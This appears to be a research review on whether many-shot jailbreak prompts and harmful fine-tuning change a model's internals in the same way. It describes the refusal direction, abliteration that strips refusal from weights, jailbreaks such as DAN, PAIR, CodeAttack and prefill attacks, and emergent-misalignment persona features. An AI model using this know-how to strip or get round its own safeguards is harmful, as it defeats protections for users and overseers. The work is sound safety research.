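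The prompt also did better than fine-tuning on the other datasets, by varying margins. One dataset had a hundred comparisons between invented things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and tested whether the model could reverse them. Another tested whether the model could combine two statements to infer a third. Fine-tuning did better than chance on this second set, but the prompt did much better. On a larger set of invented facts about 110 categories of animals and objects, the prompt did moderately better. Neither method did well when the training text gave only one fact about a category.

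This is direct evidence against claim (b), that reading N examples gives the same output as training on them. As in Shen and colleagues' experiment, the large number of training steps could explain a difference in degree. That explanation is less convincing for the celebrities, because training moved the model away from the right answer while the prompt brought it close to perfect accuracy. The sceptics expected this kind of difference. The Bayesian view is compatible with the prompt's success, since a model that infers what is true from the text can reverse a statement, but it doesn't predict any particular result for fine-tuning.

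The result may not carry over to jailbreaks. In most of these tests, the model had instructions to answer a question using the documents in its prompt, so it could look up the relevant sentence and reason from it. A many-shot prompt contains no sentence that answers the new request, and the model instead picks up a way of behaving. The closest match in the study is a preliminary test in which the model had to learn a made-up mathematical procedure from examples and combine its rules in new ways. The prompt did better than fine-tuning there too, especially with few examples. Lampinen and colleagues tested only one model, and they warn that nonsense words may have interfered with its performance.

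They also closed the gap by having a model write out rephrasings, reversals and other conclusions from the training text, then fine-tuning on these as well as the original. This did about as well as the prompt on the celebrity set and sometimes better on the others. So the weights can hold much of what the prompt provided, but training on the original examples alone didn't put it there. The fine-tuning view could account for this if reading a prompt is like training on the examples plus everything the model can infer from them. But the formula of Chen and colleagues sums only over the examples, so supporters would have to specify which inferences to add before the view could predict how far a harmful prompt's effect will spread to other requests.

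## Do both attacks make the same change inside the model?

Harmful fine-tuning and several kinds of jailbreak prompt weaken the internal signal that normally leads a model to refuse. Many-shot prompts may do the same, but I found no published measurement of that signal under a many-shot prompt. The evidence on claim (c), that both attacks change the activations in the same way, therefore comes from other prompt attacks and from harmless tasks. Most of it suggests that prompting and training can produce similar behaviour from quite different activations.

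### Removing a safeguard or bypassing it

Let W be one of a model's weight matrices before safety training, and ΔW the change that safety training made to it. For an activation a, the safety-trained model computes W·a + ΔW·a, where the second term is safety training's contribution. Harmful fine-tuning can remove this contribution by reversing ΔW, or outweigh it by changing the weights further. A prompt cannot alter ΔW, but it does change a. If the demonstrations change a so that ΔW·a is close to zero, ΔW has almost no effect, though it is still in the weights.

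For example, suppose ΔW multiplies the second entry of the activation by 2 and adds the result to a refusal score. For a harmful request with the activation (1, 3), it adds 6. Demonstrations that change the activation to (3, 0.5) reduce this to 1, and so does fine-tuning that cuts the multiplier from 2 to 1/3. But the two attacks can still differ on another request. If its activation is (1, 9), the fine-tuned model adds 3, while the amount added under the prompt depends on how the demonstrations change that activation.

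The token patch hides this difference. When the demonstrations have moved a to where ΔW no longer affects it, the patch has to cancel ΔW·a to reproduce the prompt's effect. A bypass written as a weight change therefore looks like a removal, but only for that token.

### What safety training adds to the weights

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) measured what ΔW does, mainly in small transformers trained on an artificial language. Each input paired an operation, which represented a verb such as "design", with text to apply it to, which represented an object such as a bicycle or a bomb. Neither part alone determined whether an input was safe. Safety training taught the models to answer unsafe inputs with a fixed "null" token. They compared three training methods and repeated some measurements on Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B.

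In the small models, ΔW contributed a lot to the activations of unsafe inputs and almost nothing to those of safe ones. Its contribution also pointed mostly in directions that W could hardly produce, so unsafe inputs formed their own cluster. Safe and unsafe inputs formed separate clusters in the Llama chat models too.

Jain and colleagues then built artificial versions of known jailbreaks. Some paired an unsafe task with a safe one, some expressed the task in a form missing from the safety data, and some added optimised inputs. Against one model, the first two kinds had success rates of 31.5% to 97.2%. The more successful the attack, the closer its activations were to those of safe inputs, and ΔW contributed little more to them than to those of safe inputs. The attacks bypassed the safeguard, which was still in the weights.

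The jailbreaks probably did not bypass ΔW completely. When Jain and colleagues scaled ΔW up beyond its trained size, a model with supervised safety training resisted jailbreaks better and did as well as before on safe inputs. If ΔW had no effect on any of the attack prompts, enlarging it would not have helped. The detailed analysis covered only successful attacks, so it may overstate how well jailbreaks in general avoid the safeguard. None of the attacks used demonstrations. Scaling ΔW up under a many-shot prompt would show whether the attacker then needs more shots.

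### The refusal direction

Researchers usually locate the refusal signal by comparing averages. They run harmful and harmless requests through a safety-trained model, record the last token's activation at one layer, and subtract:

r = average activation on harmful requests − average activation on harmless requests

The result, r, is the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that it controls refusal in 13 open chat models, according to *Revisiting JBShield* (2026). Adding it to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests, while removing it stopped them from refusing harmful ones and left their general abilities intact.

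Researchers remove the direction by subtracting from each activation h its component along r. This leaves h − (r̂·h)r̂, where r̂ is r scaled to length one. For example, if r̂ is (0, 1), the activation (3, 4) becomes (3, 0). Applying the same operation to the weight matrices that write into the activations makes the removal permanent, which practitioners call abliteration. Researchers can measure the projection r̂·h, a single number, under either attack.

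A single direction does not capture all of refusal. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), which repeated the experiment, removing the direction reduced refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) found that removing one direction suppressed refusal in smaller Qwen3 models but not in those with eight billion weights or more. In larger models, two attacks could therefore produce the same projection onto that direction and still differ in other parts of the refusal signal.

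Prompt attacks do reduce the projection. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) reports that the activations of jailbreak prompts are much less similar to the refusal direction than those of plain harmful requests. But *HARC* (2026), which also tracked a direction for harmfulness, found that prompt attacks get there in different ways:

| Attack | Refusal signal in the prompt | Harmfulness signal in the prompt |
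|---|---|---|
| DAN, a role-play prompt | suppressed | intact |
| PAIR, in which another model keeps rewording the request | active | negative |
| CodeAttack, which hides the request in a programming task | suppressed | suppressed |

All three can get a model to comply, but if prompt attacks differ this much from one another, they can't all match harmful fine-tuning. Many-shot prompts could resemble any of the three or none. The activation drift that Chen and colleagues observed doesn't settle this, because they did not measure it along the refusal direction.

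### Recognising harm without refusing

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found the harmfulness and refusal signals at different places in the input to three chat models, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B. At the last token of the user's request, activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful. At the last token of the whole input, after the markers that close the user's turn, they grouped by whether the model went on to refuse. Deleting those markers reduced Llama-3's refusals of harmful requests from 96% to 58.9%, so much of the refusal signal seems to form at the markers.

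To test whether the signals have different effects, they extracted a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. They then asked the model whether a harmless request could cause harm, instructing it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". A model can therefore have a strong refusal signal without classifying the request as harmful, and presumably the reverse.

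Chen and colleagues measured the drift at the final token. On this evidence, a question's position on the map at that token depends more on whether the model will comply than on whether it recognises harm. The harmful question's move to the harmless side may therefore show only that the model was about to answer it. Zhao and colleagues make the same point about jailbreak prompts in general. Measuring the last token of the question as well would show whether the demonstrations also change how harmful the question appears to the model.

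Other prompt attacks differ in whether the model still recognises the request as harmful. Zhao and colleagues scored how harmful a request appears to the model by comparing its activation with the average activations for harmful and harmless requests. At least 91% of the successful attacks that used optimised nonsense suffixes still scored as harmful. For role-play templates, the share was 100% on both Llama models but 53.5% on Qwen2. For requests reworded to be persuasive, it was between 41.6% and 75%. Persuasion therefore often hid the harm from the model, while the other attacks mostly suppressed refusal without stopping the model from recognising the harm.

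The same team fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 harmful requests with compliant answers. The models began to comply with new harmful requests, but their harmfulness scores hardly changed, regardless of the number of training examples. The refusal direction also survived. The researchers recomputed it using harmful requests that the fine-tuned model now accepted, and adding it to harmless requests still produced high refusal rates, though the effect weakened slightly with more training. In this case, harmful fine-tuning left most of the safeguard in place and changed how the model acted on it.

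The damage may have been so limited partly because the training pushed the model towards text it could already write. Zhao and colleagues had produced the compliant answers by steering the same model away from refusal. Harmful answers from another source might require larger changes.

The two directions may also help explain how the attacks spread between topics. In Qwen2, refusal directions for different kinds of harm were very similar, with an average cosine of 0.89 for the category covering hate and violence. The harmfulness directions were less alike, at 0.6 for the same category. An attack that weakens the shared refusal direction should therefore spread easily between topics. This fits fine-tuning better than it fits the many-shot prompt of Anil and colleagues that used only discrimination examples and failed on deception requests. A prompt might act on the more topic-specific harmfulness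 signal, but Claude 2.0 may also organise refusal differently from Qwen2.

### Fine-tuned models that no longer judge harm

Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Behind Harmful Compliance*, reached a different conclusion about what fine-tuning leaves intact. They made Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B harmful in three ways: fine-tuning on harmful questions and answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded harmful answers, and abliteration. Each method brought the models close to the maximum score on a five-point harmfulness scale.

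The models were then asked whether harmful requests broke safety policy and whether an assistant should refuse them. The reinforcement-learned models judged the requests about as well as the originals did, but the fine-tuned models did much worse. Restoring the original refusal direction largely repaired the abliterated models, partly repaired the reinforcement-learned ones, and had almost no effect on the fine-tuned ones. Kabir and Tiganj conclude that fine-tuning changes the model broadly instead of suppressing one feature.

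But their fine-tuning did a lot of other damage. Llama's score fell from 76.9 to 2.4 on a test of school mathematics and from 68.3 to zero on a programming test. Qwen's score on a test of following instructions fell from 68.9 to 24.9. A model this damaged would struggle to fill in a questionnaire about harm even if its activations still represented the harm. Zhao and colleagues read the activations directly, so both findings could be right. Kabir and Tiganj also acknowledge that they had to train further to match the harmfulness of the other methods, which caused more degradation, and that the learning rates and numbers of updates differed.

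Another of their tests bears on removal and bypass. They added an instruction to reflect on safety before answering and compared the harmfulness scores:

| Attack on the weights | Qwen, no reflection | Qwen, with reflection | Llama, no reflection | Llama, with reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 4.8 | 4.1 | 4.9 | 2.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 5.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 2.7 |

The instruction barely affected fine-tuned Qwen, but it lowered fine-tuned Llama's score slightly more than the reinforcement-learned Llama's. Kabir and Tiganj describe the fine-tuned models as barely responsive to the instruction, but some of the safeguard remained usable in at least one of them. The written warning that Anil and colleagues tested also stopped nearly all many-shot attacks. We would expect a warning to work well against a bypass, which leaves the safeguard in the weights, but a warning can evidently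 also work against some changes to the weights.

A measurement at the end of the prompt can also miss what happens during the answer. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) tested a harmfully fine-tuned Qwen2.5 coding model on 110 HarmBench requests. For 68 requests, the initial probability of refusing was between 0.6 and 0.9, yet 52 of those ended in harmful content. *HARC* found the opposite pattern with the DAN and PAIR jailbreaks, where the refusal signal became strong again once the model was answering, too late to stop it. A comparison of many-shot prompting with fine-tuning would need to measure the refusal signal during the answer too, because the two attacks could match at the last token of the prompt and diverge afterwards.

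### Directions for harmful personas

Vetter and colleagues made similar measurements on emergent misalignment. They compared four open models before and after the training that causes it, using sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features. The training strengthened features related to jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety. Steering a single feature made normal models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and could also bring the rate in misaligned models almost back to its original level.

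This suggests that the attacks could overlap by acting on the same features. Fine-tuning strengthens features for certain characters that the model learned in pretraining, and a prompt full of misbehaviour might activate them for the length of a conversation. That would fit the Bayesian view, in which both attacks make behaviour the model has already learned more likely. To test this, researchers would have to measure those features while the model processes a many-shot prompt.

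Researchers also commonly use persona vectors, which they compute by subtracting average activations, as they do for the refusal direction. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) describes 2025 work in which researchers used these vectors to screen training data. They also steered the model along a trait's vector during training, which removed the pressure to learn that trait. If one vector captured both attacks, a prompt and a training run that produced the same misbehaviour should both move the activations along it.

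Even two ways of fine-tuning don't always make the same change inside the model. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* finds that how broadly misalignment spreads depends on the fine-tuning method. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a comparison of full fine-tuning, which can change every weight freely, with low-rank adaptation, which restricts the change to a matrix of low rank. Both started from the same 32-billion-weight model and trained on the same insecure code. Low-rank adaptation moved the activations along the persona direction. As the rank rose, the movement aligned less with that direction, and under full fine-tuning it pointed at least slightly the opposite way (the cosine changed sign).

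The direction's causal role is also unclear. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports another experiment in which steering a model away from the persona during full fine-tuning raised broad misalignment from about 24% to about 51%, while steering with a random vector of the same size lowered it. Yet removing the direction by projection, with the same data and fine-tuning method, reduced misalignment. The steering result may not hold generally, because it comes from one seven-billion-weight model with a single training run per condition. Still, if the persona direction isn't a reliable sign of fine-tuning, a match along it between a prompt and one fine-tuned model would be weak evidence that prompting and fine-tuning make the same change inside the model.

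Comparing whole shifts for individual requests would be more informative. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) measured the shift in each request's activation as the difference between its values before and after fine-tuning. The shifts for evaluation requests resembled those for training requests nearly as closely as the training shifts resembled each other. Steering the model along the training shift could induce misaligned behaviour. Researchers could compute the same difference for a request with and without a many-shot prompt, then measure the angle between that shift and the one from fine-tuning.

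### The same task learned in two ways

Harmless tasks allow a more direct comparison. In *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024) used MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They either put five examples in the prompt or fine-tuned the model to a comparable accuracy. They then looked for clusters among the activations of the last token and checked whether the clusters matched the subject of the question or the letter of the answer. The adjusted Rand index measures this match and is 0 when the match is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

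| Model | Match with subject, five examples in the prompt (early layers) | Match with answer, five examples in the prompt (late layers) | Match with answer, fine-tuned (late layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.82 | below 0.05 | about 0.25 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.63 | below 0.05 | about 0.20 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.72 | 0.35 to 0.40 | about 0.45 |

Without examples, the match with the subject in the early layers was below 0.27. Examples in the prompt therefore mainly sharpened the early layers' grouping of questions by subject, while fine-tuning mainly changed the later layers, where the model forms its answer. If the two attacks follow this pattern, many-shot jailbreaking would change how the model first processes a harmful request, and harmful fine-tuning would change how it uses the result to answer.

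Some of the early grouping may come from text the prompts had in common. MMLU supplies only five examples per subject for prompts, so questions on the same subject probably shared much of their prompt. The difference between the methods shrank in the largest model, where the late layers looked similar, and Doimo and colleagues think the methods converge as models become larger and more accurate. Most of the evidence on refusal comes from models with seven or eight billion weights, so a difference found there might not exist in the much larger models that companies deploy.

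*Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Confavreux, Singh and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the comparison that is missing for refusal. The researchers had Llama-3-8B sort pairs of whole numbers into two classes with meaningless labels. They gave it the same examples in the same order, either in the prompt or as training data, with up to 200 examples of each class. A straight line separated the classes, so the researchers could see exactly where the model placed the boundary.

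Fine-tuning and prompting with examples gave similar accuracy on new pairs, and accuracy improved at a similar speed. This behaviour seems to support the fine-tuning view, but the activations inside the model differed. By the middle layers, fine-tuning had collapsed them into two opposite groups, one for each label. With examples in the prompt, the activations kept more detail about the individual numbers in every layer. The same difference appeared in Qwen3-8B. Low-rank adaptation reduced the collapse, but its activations were still much closer to those from full fine-tuning than to those from prompting.

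The collapse deepened as training continued, so a single small step per example might cause less of it. But the result fits poorly with the equivalence that Chen and colleagues claim, because models with equal accuracy had clearly different activations. If refusal followed the same pattern, a fine-tuned model's activations would mainly reflect that it will comply, while a prompted model would still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The results of Zhao and colleagues count against the prediction about fine-tuned models, since recognition of harm survived their fine-tuning.

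Confavreux and colleagues also found that a model can continue a pattern in the prompt instead of learning the task. When the two labels alternated in the prompt, the model gave each new pair the next label in the sequence, whatever the pair's numbers. With longer repeating patterns, the effect weakened or disappeared. A many-shot jailbreak has the simplest possible pattern, since every answer in it complies. Some of its success could come from the model continuing that pattern, which would not require a change in how the model judges harm or anything like a gradient step.

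### Why a shared direction does not prove a shared mechanism

In many models, refusal depends heavily on the refusal direction, so almost any successful attack has to weaken it or change the computation that follows it. Showing that two attacks both lower the projection onto this direction therefore adds little to knowing that both make the model comply.

Different causes can produce the same projection. Suppose the refusal signal equals the harmfulness signal times a weight w, minus a suppression s that comes from the prompt. A harmful request has a harmfulness signal of 4, so with w at 1 and no suppression, the refusal signal is also 4. Fine-tuning that lowers w to 0.25 reduces the refusal signal to 1, and so does a prompt that adds a suppression of 3. Doubling the harmfulness signal to 8 reveals the difference, because the refusal signal rises to 2 in the fine-tuned model and 5 in the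 prompted one.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) tested this kind of intervention on a related prompt attack, the prefill attack, in which the attacker writes the opening of the assistant's answer and lets the model continue. As in many-shot jailbreaking, the model sees compliant text in the assistant's own turn. In a Qwen and a Phi model, adding the harmfulness direction back, at four layers and three strengths, did not selectively restore refusal. Cutting the early-layer attention that carries information from the prefilled words, or inserting an internal state associated with refusing, raised refusal to between 24% and 78% and reduced harmful content to between 1% and 18%.

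Two controls make this result more convincing: cutting attention in the late layers and inserting a random vector of the same size each left refusal at 4% or below. The attack therefore depends on information that moves through the first half of the network, and a stronger harmfulness signal does not undo it. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* measured refusal by matching set phrases, a method that can miscount, but a separate score for harmful content consistently moved in the opposite direction to refusal.

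A comparable test of claim (c) would start with one safety-trained model, a many-shot prompt, and a copy of the model fine-tuned on the demonstrations in that prompt. The researchers would adjust the number of shots or training steps until the prompted model and the fine-tuned copy complied equally often with new requests, so that a difference in strength could not be mistaken for a difference in mechanism. They would then record how each attack shifts the activations for each request, at the end of the request, at the end of the prompt and during the answer.

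The decisive test would be to subtract the average shift caused by the prompt from the fine-tuned model's activations, and the average shift caused by fine-tuning from the prompted model's activations. If the attacks make the same change, both subtractions should restore refusal, while subtracting random vectors of the same size should not. The averages would have to be computed on different requests from those used for testing, because a shift computed for one request can cancel the attack on that request by construction. Kabir and Tiganj's repair experiment shows that such tests can distinguish attacks with nearly equal harmfulness scores, and a many-shot prompt could be added to it as a fourth condition.
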